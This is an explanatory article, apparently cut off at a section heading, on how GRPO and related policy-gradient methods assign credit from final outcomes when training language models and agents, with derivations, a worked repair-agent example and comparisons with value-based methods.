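# Credit assignment from final outcomes in language-model reinforcement learning: how GRPO does it and how it compares with value-based methods

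## The problem: one verdict for many decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that led to good results more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text. The model attempts a task by writing an answer or making a series of tool calls, a check scores the result, and an update adjusts the model's parameters. The check may compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a test suite on a software repair.

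That check usually runs once, at the end. By then the model may have written thousands of tokens (the word fragments that make up its text) or called tools dozens of times, and a single score covers all of it. Some of those choices helped, some did damage that later steps repaired, and many made no difference. Credit assignment means deciding which choices the score should make more likely and which less likely. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, spreads the score evenly over everything the model wrote in an attempt. Value-based methods instead learn to predict how well an attempt is going and use that prediction to distinguish between steps.

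### From a score to an update

The model being trained is usually called the policy, written π, with parameters θ. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formulation for text. The action aₜ at step t is the next token, and the state sₜ is the prompt plus every token generated so far. The next state is the current state with the new token appended, so the only randomness is in sampling the tokens. A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is one complete attempt at the task, starting from the prompt.

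The reward rₜ is zero at every step except the last, where the verifier (the program or test that checks the result) supplies a score, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. This arrangement goes by the name of outcome-only reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which here comes to that one score:

R(τ) = Σₜ rₜ = the final score

Textbooks often multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Kazemnejad and colleagues do not discount the return, so a correct answer is worth the same after ten tokens or ten thousand. They train the model to increase J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average return over tasks and sampled attempts. Their objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but this does not affect how the score is divided among the steps.

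The value V of a state is the return to expect if the current policy carries on from there. The action value Q is the same expectation with the next action already fixed, and the advantage A is the difference between the two:

V(s) = E[R(τ) | s]

Q(s, a) = E[R(τ) | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With a score of 1 or 0, the value is simply the policy's chance of success from that point. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average at that state, and since V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, the advantages at any state average out to zero. In pure text the action settles the next state, and the advantage of a token reduces to the change in value across it:

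A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At the last token, the score replaces the next value. Summing these changes over a whole attempt cancels the intermediate values and leaves R(τ) − V(s₀). If the policy solves a certain problem a quarter of the time and has just solved it, the total credit is 0.75, and the question is how to divide it among the tokens.

The update itself comes from the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's token probabilities and, where there is an environment, of the environment's responses. Differentiating the average return, and using the identity ∇P = P ∇ log P, turns that product into a sum:

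∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Each term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) points towards parameters that make this action more probable in this state, and the return sets how far to move. The environment's responses do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient and training needs no model of the environment. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that REINFORCE assigns the full return to every action.

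With scores of 1 and 0 the formula has an awkward side. Every token of a successful attempt gets a push upwards, and failed attempts contribute nothing at all. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), a reference score, from the return. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, the average gradient stays where it was, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) · b(s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

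What changes is the noise. Taking the value V(s) as the baseline gives the form that most methods aim for:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The true advantages of a language model's tokens are unknown, so every practical method estimates them. Practitioners also call the estimate "the advantage", even when it is crude, which causes confusion.

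### An old problem, and why delay makes it hard

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". With games such as chess in mind, Minsky considered the simplest answer, which is to divide the credit equally, so that if a win took a million decisions, each would get a millionth. He thought this could work in special cases where the parts being reinforced are close to independent, but that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

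The term "temporal credit assignment" comes from Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Cichosz's *Truncating Temporal Differences* describes the problem as assigning credit or blame for overall outcomes to individual actions, which may have been taken several steps before the outcome could be observed. Structural credit assignment instead determines which internal parts of the learner were responsible. In a language model, backpropagation does this by computing how each parameter affects a token's probability. Temporal credit assignment concerns the number that multiplies this gradient.

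Delay makes that number hard to find, mainly because, as Pignatelli and colleagues note, the count of alternative futures between an influential action and its outcome often grows combinatorially with the distance between them. Many methods fall back on recency and give most credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. If an agent ends each job by writing a summary, these methods would give most of the credit to the summary.

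Sparse influence is a different problem from delay, though people often confuse the two. A late outcome can depend on nearly every action, and an early one on very few. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a further complication they call dilution, where many routes lead to success and no single choice is necessary for it. In their introductory example, an agent's first move alone decides the reward. Any policy that makes the right first move is optimal, so the later moves are part of optimal behaviour even though they contribute nothing to the reward. Finding a policy that wins is therefore easier than finding out why it wins. Both require some attempt to succeed. If none does, the problem is exploration, and no method of assigning credit will help.

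Language models' solutions seem to have few decisive steps, at least on short problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues studied solutions to competition-level problems from the MATH dataset. They estimated the chance of success before and after each reasoning step by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. Most steps barely changed this chance. In one example from the paper, a single step supplies the key idea, and the model always reaches the right answer after that. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and the solutions were short by present standards, so the proportions may not carry over to a model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. But if most steps have an advantage near zero, dividing credit evenly gives most of it to steps that barely affected the outcome.

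### What counts as one decision

Credit can be assigned to units larger than a token. Zhang arranges the possible units in a hierarchy, in which a trajectory divides into turns, a turn into segments such as single reasoning steps, and a segment into tokens. A turn is one complete model response in an interactive task, usually followed by an observation from a tool, a user or an environment. The probability of a turn is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Giving a turn an advantage of +0.3 therefore means multiplying the gradient of each of its tokens' log-probabilities by +0.3.

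Some methods treat the whole response as one action, so they only need to estimate the value of the prompt. Kazemnejad and colleagues compute one advantage per reasoning step, which all the tokens in the step share. They do this rather than compute one per token to save computation, since each additional unit adds a state whose value has to be estimated.

Assigning credit to larger units hides differences within them. Suppose a turn begins "The failure comes from the cache". At the token level, most of the advantage probably belongs to "cache", since the words before it could have introduced any diagnosis. Treating the whole turn as one unit gives "The failure comes from" the same advantage as "cache". This hardly matters for one short sentence, but it matters more when a turn contains several pages of reasoning, with false starts and corrections, before a one-line command.

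How much there is to blur depends on the task. Zhang gives rough ranges for some common benchmarks:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (competition-level problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME (a harder mathematics competition) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld, WebShop (simulated household and shopping tasks) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
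| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, all in one turn, while agents in one SWE-bench set-up averaged about 131,000 tokens over about 64 turns, or roughly 2,000 per turn. The agent's run is less than six times as long in tokens, but something outside the model may respond at each of its turns. Part of an agent's total may also be text returned by tools, which the sum in the policy gradient leaves out because the policy did not choose it.

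Zhang warns against any fixed rule for how noise in learning grows with the length of a run, such as 64 turns making it 64 times as noisy. The noise also depends on the baseline, the trajectories the policy happens to produce and how the gradients of different actions vary together. The survey does cite an experiment in which agents that learned from one sparse score per episode settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, but it treats this as evidence that such a failure can happen, not as a general rule about length.

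### What an environment adds

For a mathematical answer, the text so far is a workable description of the state. When the policy acts on something outside its own text, the state also includes everything else that determines what can happen next, such as the files on the disk, the contents of a database and the session data behind a web page. The policy observes only part of this state. It sees the rows a query returned but not the database itself, and it finds out what a folder contains only by listing it. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and the policy has to choose each action based on the history of what it has observed.

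The environment's responses can be random too. A request times out, a page has changed since yesterday, or a test passes on one run and fails on the next because two processes race each other. The simple rule for the advantage in text, value after minus value before, then needs an average over the possible next states s′. While no intermediate reward arrives, that gives:

A(s, a) = E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s)

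The same action can lead to different next states, and a single run shows only one of them. The change in value across a turn therefore reflects both the quality of the decision and luck. For example, if an agent calls a service that happens to be down, the value drops even if calling it was a good decision.

Zhang distinguishes three cases that a low score does not: the agent had the information but chose badly, it lacked the information and could not have obtained it, or it rightly spent a turn finding something out but had not yet made use of it. In principle, advantages handle the third case well, because a useful discovery raises the chance of success immediately, long before any repair begins. But that rise is hard to estimate from final scores.

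Hidden state can do more than add noise: it can make it impossible to tell from text, action and score alone which action deserves the credit. In a small example constructed by Zhang, a hidden coin decides which of two actions occurs, the visible text never varies, and every recorded run succeeds. The records are consistent with a world in which action 1 would have worked in every run and action 0 only in the half where it occurred. They are equally consistent with the reverse. The problem arises here because the action depends on the hidden coin. A policy that samples its next action from the visible text alone removes that dependence, so fresh attempts by the current policy avoid this particular problem. It remains in old logs of agents or people who could see more than the recorded text.

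An agent also takes many kinds of action. In one job it may draw up a plan, choose a tool, fill in the tool's arguments, write to a user, recover from an error and tidy the formatting. The steps of a mathematical derivation are more alike, and a checker can often confirm each one separately. A search query is harder to judge separately because its value depends on what the search returns, and often on what the agent does with the results. Token count is a poor guide to an action's importance, since a ten-token command can wreck a repository and a two-thousand-token patch can be routine once the agent has diagnosed the problem correctly.

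### A repair agent in four turns

We can compare the methods on the same numbers with a small invented example. An agent has four turns to fix a bug in a program. It reads the code, diagnoses the bug, patches the program and reports what it did. A test suite then gives a score of 1 or 0. Only the diagnosis affects the probability of success, which is 0.8 after diagnosis A and 0.2 after diagnosis B, whatever patch and report the agent then writes. The policy picks each diagnosis half the time. The remaining randomness comes from the tests, which sometimes fail a good repair and sometimes pass a bad one.

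Before the diagnosis the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The rest follows from the definitions:

| Turn | Value before | Value after | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Diagnose: A | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2. Diagnose: B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3. Patch | 0.8 or 0.2 | unchanged | 0 |
| 4. Report | 0.8 or 0.2 | unchanged | 0 |

A trajectory with diagnosis A that passes the tests ends 0.5 above the starting value, with 0.3 due to the diagnosis and 0.2 to luck. If the same work fails, the diagnosis still contributes +0.3, and bad luck contributes −0.8.

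These advantages depend on the current policy. If training raises the probability of A to 0.9, the value before the diagnosis becomes 0.74, and the advantages shift to +0.06 for A and −0.54 for B. Diagnosis A still leads to success as often as before, but the policy now usually chooses it, so there is less to gain by reinforcing it.

The example is small enough to work out what a poor estimate of the advantage costs. Let one parameter z control the diagnosis, with the probability of A equal to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that z = 0 gives the even split. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is then +0.5 when the policy picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. Let another parameter control, in the same way, a choice between two equally good patches. Each trajectory contributes its gradient times some multiplier, and the table gives the average contribution and its standard deviation, or spread,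 for three multipliers:

| Multiplier | Diagnosis: average | Diagnosis: spread | Patch: average | Patch: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score R | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.35 |
| R − 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True advantage | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are right on average. Even the raw score, which is the same for every turn, favours diagnosis A by the correct amount and favours neither patch. But with the raw score or the baseline, any single trajectory pushes the policy randomly towards one of the two patches. With a baseline of 0.5, that push typically has a size of 0.25, larger than the real signal of 0.15 at the diagnosis. Averaging over eight trajectories reduces the spread at the patch to about 0.09. A longer job would have dozens of such irrelevant turns, each adding a random push, and in a real model these pushes would all act on the same parameters. The true advantages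 remove the noise entirely here because of the even split, but this shouldn't be expected in general.

Training has only samples to go on. Suppose the policy attempts the repair eight times and the diagnoses happen to split evenly:

| Diagnosis | Final scores | Success rate in the sample | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Four of the eight attempts succeed, but one of them contains the worse diagnosis, and one of the failed attempts contains the better one. A method that uses only the final score of each attempt will reinforce the worse diagnosis and discourage the better one, along with every line of code and every sentence of the report in the same attempt.

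## Computing the group-relative advantage

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, rescales the result, and uses it as the advantage of every token in that attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and most later variants adjust that original version.

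### The recipe

One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and keep a frozen copy of the current policy, π_old.
2. For each task, sample a group of G trajectories from π_old.
3. Score every trajectory, which gives R₁, …, R_G.
4. Subtract the group's mean from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Give the result to every token in the trajectory and update the policy.

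Steps 3 and 4 produce the group-relative advantage of trajectory i, where the hat marks an estimate:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

The update then raises this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|τᵢ|) Σₜ { min( wᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

|τᵢ| is the number of tokens the policy wrote in trajectory i, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. The weight wᵢₜ is the probability ratio between the policy now and the policy that did the sampling:

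wᵢₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio matters because a developer may take several updates from one batch of trajectories to reduce sampling, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that generated them. The clip limits how far the policy moves on this old data. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if the advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if it is negative. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so if a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient that would bring it back still applies. GRPO takes all of this from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method it was designed to simplify.

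Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from the averaging and the penalty, each token contributed Âᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) to the gradient. This is REINFORCE with an estimated advantage in place of the return.

The last term holds the policy near a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which training started. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

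D = x − log x − 1, with x = π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) / π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

D is zero where the two models agree and positive where they differ. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, D is about 0.19. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, so the penalty for that token is below 0.01, which is small next to an advantage of around 1. PPO training for language models had usually included this penalty in the reward at each token, but Shao and colleagues moved it into the objective to avoid complicating the advantage calculation.

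Many developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the policy has to stay close to the reward model's training data when the reward model is learned, because such a model is only accurate on similar text, but a rule-based verifier doesn't have this limit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes KL penalties as less common since the field turned to verifiable rewards.

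Shao and colleagues dropped the value model, the second network PPO uses to predict how well an attempt is going, for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy and needs comparable memory and computation. It is also hard to train to predict correctly at every token, because usually only the last token receives a score. They added that comparing answers to the same question suits reward models, which developers usually train on such comparisons.

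DeepSeekMath scored outputs with a trained reward model rather than by checking answers. It sampled 64 outputs for each of about 144,000 questions, and accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also tested a variant that scores each reasoning step.

The same calculation works for interactive tasks. *SLIC* (2026) trains small models to tune analog circuits through a simulator, and the trajectory-level version of GRPO it uses gives every generated token in every turn of a trajectory the same advantage.

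### Eight attempts at the repair

The repair agent's eight attempts had four passes and four failures. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so a pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a failure has −1. To see what happens at a turn that makes no difference, suppose the agent also chose between two equally good patches, X and Y:

| Attempt | Diagnosis | Patch | Score | GRPO advantage, all four turns | True advantage of the diagnosis |
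|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 1 | +1 | +0.3 |
| 2 | A | X | 1 | +1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | A | Y | 1 | +1 | +0.3 |
| 4 | A | Y | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
| 5 | B | X | 1 | +1 | −0.3 |
| 6 | B | X | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 7 | B | Y | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 8 | B | Y | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

Attempts 4 and 5 are misleading because GRPO assigns the good diagnosis in attempt 4 an advantage of −1, the same as the bad diagnosis in attempt 7, and assigns the bad diagnosis in attempt 5 an advantage of +1. The reading, patch and report turns have a true advantage of zero in all eight attempts, yet GRPO assigns each one +1 or −1.

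The net effect across all the attempts, however, favours diagnosis A, as it should. The four attempts with A have an average advantage of (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the four with B have an average of −0.5.

### Why equal credit can still teach the right step

This was no accident of the sample. Take any state s in which the policy chose action a, and let b be a baseline that does not depend on that choice. Among all trajectories that pass through this state and take this action, the average return is Q(s, a) by definition. The average multiplier is therefore

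E[R − b | s, a] = Q(s, a) − b = A(s, a) + (V(s) − b)

The first part is the true advantage. The second is the same for every action available at that state, so it drops out of the average gradient, as any baseline does. What remains is

E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = E[ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

So on average, each action gets the update that its true advantage would give, even though every action in a trajectory receives the same number. Everything else that affects the outcome, such as later choices and flaky tests, varies between attempts and averages out. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation only changes the scale. In a large group of repair attempts, A would average (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.6 and B would average −0.6, twice their true advantages of ±0.3. In the sample of eight, the averages were +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

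After diagnosis A the value is 0.8, so the same formula gives both patches an average advantage of +0.6. After B, both average −0.6. Neither number measures how much the choice of patch contributed. X and Y get the same average advantage in the same state and their gradients point in opposite directions, so their updates cancel on average.

In a small sample, they need not cancel. In the table, the attempts with patch X scored 1, 1, 1, 0 and those with Y scored 1, 0, 0, 0. The average advantage is +0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y, the same as for the diagnoses, so we can't tell from these eight scores which decision mattered. Chance often produces a gap this large. With four attempts on each patch and four passes in all, 34 of the 70 equally likely ways to match patches with scores give one at least as large.

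More attempts make it easier to distinguish the diagnosis from the patch. Without the division by the standard deviation, the true gradient was 0.15 at the diagnosis and 0 at the patch. Averaged over a hundred such groups from an unchanged policy, the estimates would be 0.15 ± 0.007 at the diagnosis and 0 ± 0.009 at the patch. Equal credit therefore requires more samples, but does not by itself push the policy in the wrong direction on average. If a developer can run only a few attempts per task, chance largely determines the updates.

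### Leaving out an attempt's own score

The derivation needs a baseline that does not depend on the action, and GRPO's group mean breaks this condition slightly. It includes the attempt's own score, which the action helped to determine. Writing the mean of the other G − 1 scores as R̄₋ᵢ shows how much harm this does:

Rᵢ − mean(R) = ((G − 1)/G) · (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ)

For a passing repair attempt, the other seven attempts have a mean score of 3/7, so it leads them by 4/7. Multiplying that by 7/8 gives 0.5, its lead over the mean of all eight. The factor is 7/8 for every attempt in the group, so including an attempt's own score in the mean shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Multiplying the learning rate by G/(G − 1) compensates for this. With the 64 outputs Shao and colleagues used, the difference is under 2%.

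The standard deviation also includes the attempt's own score, but its effect there is not a constant factor, because the divisor differs from group to group.

The version that compares each attempt only with the others goes by the name of REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO:

g = (1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought RLOO to language models and credit it to Kool and colleagues (2019). They treat the whole response as one action, so ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. In their experiments, a reward model trained on human preferences scored single responses, and RLOO beat PPO for every model and dataset. They also found that PPO's clip took effect in under 5% of cases, because the policy hardly changed between sampling and updating, and that removing the clip made little difference.

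RLOO also works for interactive episodes. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives it for runs of many steps. Each run has one advantage, which multiplies the log-probability of every action, and the estimator divides by n − 1 where a plain average over n runs would divide by n. RLOO and GRPO assign credit within a trajectory in the same way. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO-style training differs from RLOO in practice mainly in the clip and in where the KL penalty is applied. GRPO as Shao and colleagues defined it also divides by the standard deviation and by length.

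### The gradient as a comparison of pairs

The leave-one-out form can be rearranged once more, and the result shows how good a group baseline can get. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the gradient is a U-statistic, a type of average that Hoeffding studied in 1948, which applies one symmetric function to every pair in a sample. Here the function is

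h(i, j) = ½ · (∇ log π(τᵢ) − ∇ log π(τⱼ)) · (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

and the gradient is the average of h over all pairs in the group. Each pair pushes the policy towards the attempt that scored higher and away from the other. Pairs with equal scores contribute nothing, so a group with only one score gives no gradient.

The eight repair attempts form 28 pairs, of which 12 have equal scores. In nine of the other 16, an attempt with diagnosis A passes and one with diagnosis B fails, and in one the reverse is true. The last six pairs compare attempts with the same diagnosis, so they add nothing to the gradient at the diagnosis. That gradient is (9 − 1) × ½ ÷ 28 = 0.143, close to the true value of 0.15. The count for the patches is identical, so the gradient there is also 0.143, although the true value is 0.

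Hoeffding's theory splits the error of such an average into parts. Zhou and colleagues compare GRPO with an "oracle" that uses the true value function as its baseline, and obtain

mean squared error = oracle's error + a remainder

The oracle's error shrinks in proportion to 1/G and the rest of GRPO's error in proportion to 1/G², so with large groups GRPO does about as well as the oracle. At the patch in the running example, a group of eight gives a gradient with a spread of 0.094, while an oracle that knows the true success rate of 0.5 would give 0.088. In a test on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions with a half-billion-parameter model, the two errors were already close at G = 8 and nearly indistinguishable at 32 and 64.

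The oracle uses the value of the prompt, V(s₀), but not the value of any later state. It uses the repair's initial 0.5 chance of success but does not account for the rise to 0.8 once the agent settled on diagnosis A. Zhou and colleagues also prove that GRPO is asymptotically optimal among estimators whose baseline depends only on the prompt, assuming that a response's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its gradient. Neither result applies to methods that assign different credit to different steps. In the example, true advantages would reduce the spread at the patch to zero, which GRPO cannot do with a finite number of attempts, whatever the group size.

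The same analysis yields a rule for choosing the group size. Suppose a training step can afford N attempts in total, from B tasks with G attempts each. The error then depends on

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between tasks, c₂ is the oracle's noise and c₃ comes from the remainder. Substituting B = N/G gives (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/N. Larger groups leave fewer tasks, which raises the first term, but they also give a better baseline, which lowers the last. The minimum is at

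G* = √(c₃/c₁)

N has dropped out, so the best group size depends on the model and the data but not on the budget.

The experiments only weakly support this rule. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and N = 1,024, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a single run per setting, the best size was 64 at two budgets and 128 at the largest budget. All 18 accuracies were between 74.9% and 78.2%, so a developer probably loses little accuracy by picking either 16 or 64.

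### What the noise depends on

Each decision contributes (R − b) · u to the gradient, where u = ∇ log π(a | s). How noisy this is depends first on how far the final score tends to lie from the baseline. At a given state,

E[(R − b)² | s] = Var(R | s) + (V(s) − b)²

The first term is the variance in the outcome that remains after this point. The second is the squared error from using one baseline for states of different value. After either diagnosis, the repair has Var(R | s) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the baseline of 0.5 is off by 0.3, which adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.25.

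Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, derive the second term for dialogue training and give it as their reason for preferring PPO. At the fifth turn, one conversation may be a negotiation that is going well and another an attempt to repair a quarrel, but a group baseline treats them alike. They expect this mismatch to grow in longer dialogues. The second term does grow as a run approaches its end, because by then most runs are clearly heading for success or failure, but the first term shrinks by the same amount on average. When b is the overall success rate p, their sum averages Var(R) = p(1 − p) at every turn, which never exceeds 0.25 for a score of 1 or 0. Length therefore changes how much of the multiplier's noise a perfect value baseline could remove, without making the multiplier noisier.

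The other factor is the size of u. When the policy is nearly certain of a token, sampling that token barely changes the gradient, so an irrelevant turn that the policy always handles in the same way adds almost no noise. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is why simple methods work for language models, since after pretraining most of the probability at each step is on a few tokens.

This makes it possible to test a common claim, that the noise grows by a fixed factor with the number of turns. Zhang's survey gives a version of it: the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns T, so at 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn. Even if the premise holds, the conclusion does not follow for noise measured as a spread. Variance is the square of the spread, and a hundredfold variance means a tenfold spread. The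 premise itself holds only in some cases. Suppose the diagnosis and a number of irrelevant turns all act on the same parameter, with b = 0.5:

| Turns besides the diagnosis | Signal | Spread | Signal ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 99 near-certain choices (99% to 1%) | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 99 independent coin flips | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| One coin flip, repeated identically 99 times | 0.15 | 25 | 0.006 |

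Going from one turn to 100 makes the ratio worse by a factor of about 3 if the choices in the added turns are nearly certain, because such choices have little effect. The factor is about 12 if the choices are independent, because they partly cancel and the spread grows with the square root of their number. It is about 120 if the turns repeat a habit, such as opening with the same flourish, because the effects add up in full. A real run mixes all three, and its turns also act on different parameters to different degrees.

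Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, replace length with decision density, ρ, the fraction of turns at which the choice of action affects the distribution of final scores. They call the other turns routine. In a debugging run, choosing which file to patch is a real decision, while choosing whether to run the whole test suite or only the failing test may be routine. They prove that under GRPO, routine turns add variance but contribute nothing to the expected gradient, whereas a method with perfect values for every state assigns these turns an advantage of exactly zero. If the number of real decisions is fixed and the routine turns stay random without being correlated, the ratio of the perfect method's signal-to-noise ratio to GRPO's grows as 1/√ρ. For a run of 100 turns, this factor is 5 with 4 real decisions and 1.4 with 50, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the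 task.

They tested this in an artificial maze of doors, where they could add any number of routine steps between the real choices. Exact values gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times that of the GRPO-style estimator with no routine steps, and 17.4 times with 50 routine steps per decision. The measurements in between followed the predicted curve very closely. The effect on learning was much smaller. With no routine steps, both methods needed about the same number of updates to reach 90% success, and with 50, the GRPO-style method needed 2.1 times as many as the other. The learning comparison used values estimated by sampling rather than exact values, but it suggests that a developer would lose less training time than the difference in signal-to-noise ratio implies.

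Pernot and Retault did not run any language-model agents, and they know of no measurement of decision density on real tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps of a solution barely change the chance of success, which suggests that decision density is low in mathematics, at least for short solutions.

In *Turn-PPO* (2025), GRPO training collapsed on multi-turn tasks, even when the researchers spread the same number of attempts over more questions. The paper attributes the collapse to high variance and to equal advantages across unequal turns. Both causes are plausible, but ruling out a few others does not establish them, and a collapse at one length does not show how noise grows with length.

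### Attempts that begin the same way

Attempts in a group often share text as well as an average score. Sullivan and Koller (2025) argue in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this shared text lets GRPO assign credit more finely than it appears to. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an attempt, not only its result.

Suppose k attempts start with exactly the same tokens. The gradient ∇ log π of each shared token is then the same in all of them, and their contributions add up:

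Σᵢ Âᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = k · (average Â of the k attempts) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The result is the same as using a process reward model that scores a shared opening by the average outcome of the attempts that begin with it. After the attempts diverge, each smaller subset that is still identical has its own average, until each attempt has only its own score. If the four repair attempts with diagnosis A were identical up to the end of the diagnosis, that opening would score 0.75 and have an advantage of +0.5, which matches the average in the table. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally, whereas Shao and colleagues divided each trajectory's loss by its length.

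The equivalence is exact but adds no information. It describes the averaging that makes equal credit work, in the special case where the attempts match word for word. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026), which presents a method that arranges an agent's attempts in a tree, calculates that averaging k attempts with the same opening divides the variance of that opening's advantage by k. This calculation treats the attempts as independent once the opening is fixed, which is only approximately true when they all share one group mean.

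Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that in 99.8% of its groups of six attempts, some attempts shared a longer opening with each other than with the rest, though a few shared words are enough to count. The overlap increased sharply during training, which fits with a policy that becomes less varied.

They also see a problem with the factor k. In their example, three of six attempts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The opening's average of 0.33 is below the group's 0.42, so GRPO lowers the opening's probability, and the factor k triples the update, even though the best attempt began with that opening. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. On five mathematics benchmarks, with two models and two settings of the KL penalty, λ-GRPO beat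 GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one dataset.

Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. With k, an opening that the policy writes half the time accounts for half the terms in the average, as it should. If the policy usually fails after this opening, the opening's true advantage is negative and the gradient should lower its probability. Removing k loses this proportionality but gives rare openings more weight, which can help a policy that would otherwise abandon a good route too early. Sullivan and Koller built such a case, a small tree in which the best path lies among bad ones. In one configuration, GRPO had stopped taking the best path by the end of training, while λ-GRPO took it about 75% of the time.

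For agents, shared openings are likely to be short. Two attempts may reach the same diagnosis in different words, and then none of its tokens count as shared. The observations must match too, because they are part of the state that the next token depends on, so a single differing timestamp in a tool's output ends the shared opening.

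## Choosing how to normalise and weight the advantage

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but how much the attempt counts depends on settings that developers often leave at their defaults. These include whether to divide by the group's standard deviation, how to average over tokens, which probability ratio to use once the policy has changed and, for agents, how to count turns. The settings determine how much weight each attempt or task gets relative to the others, and some also change what the training maximises. None of them helps to separate the credit for the repair agent's diagnosis from the credit for its report.

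### Dividing by the standard deviation

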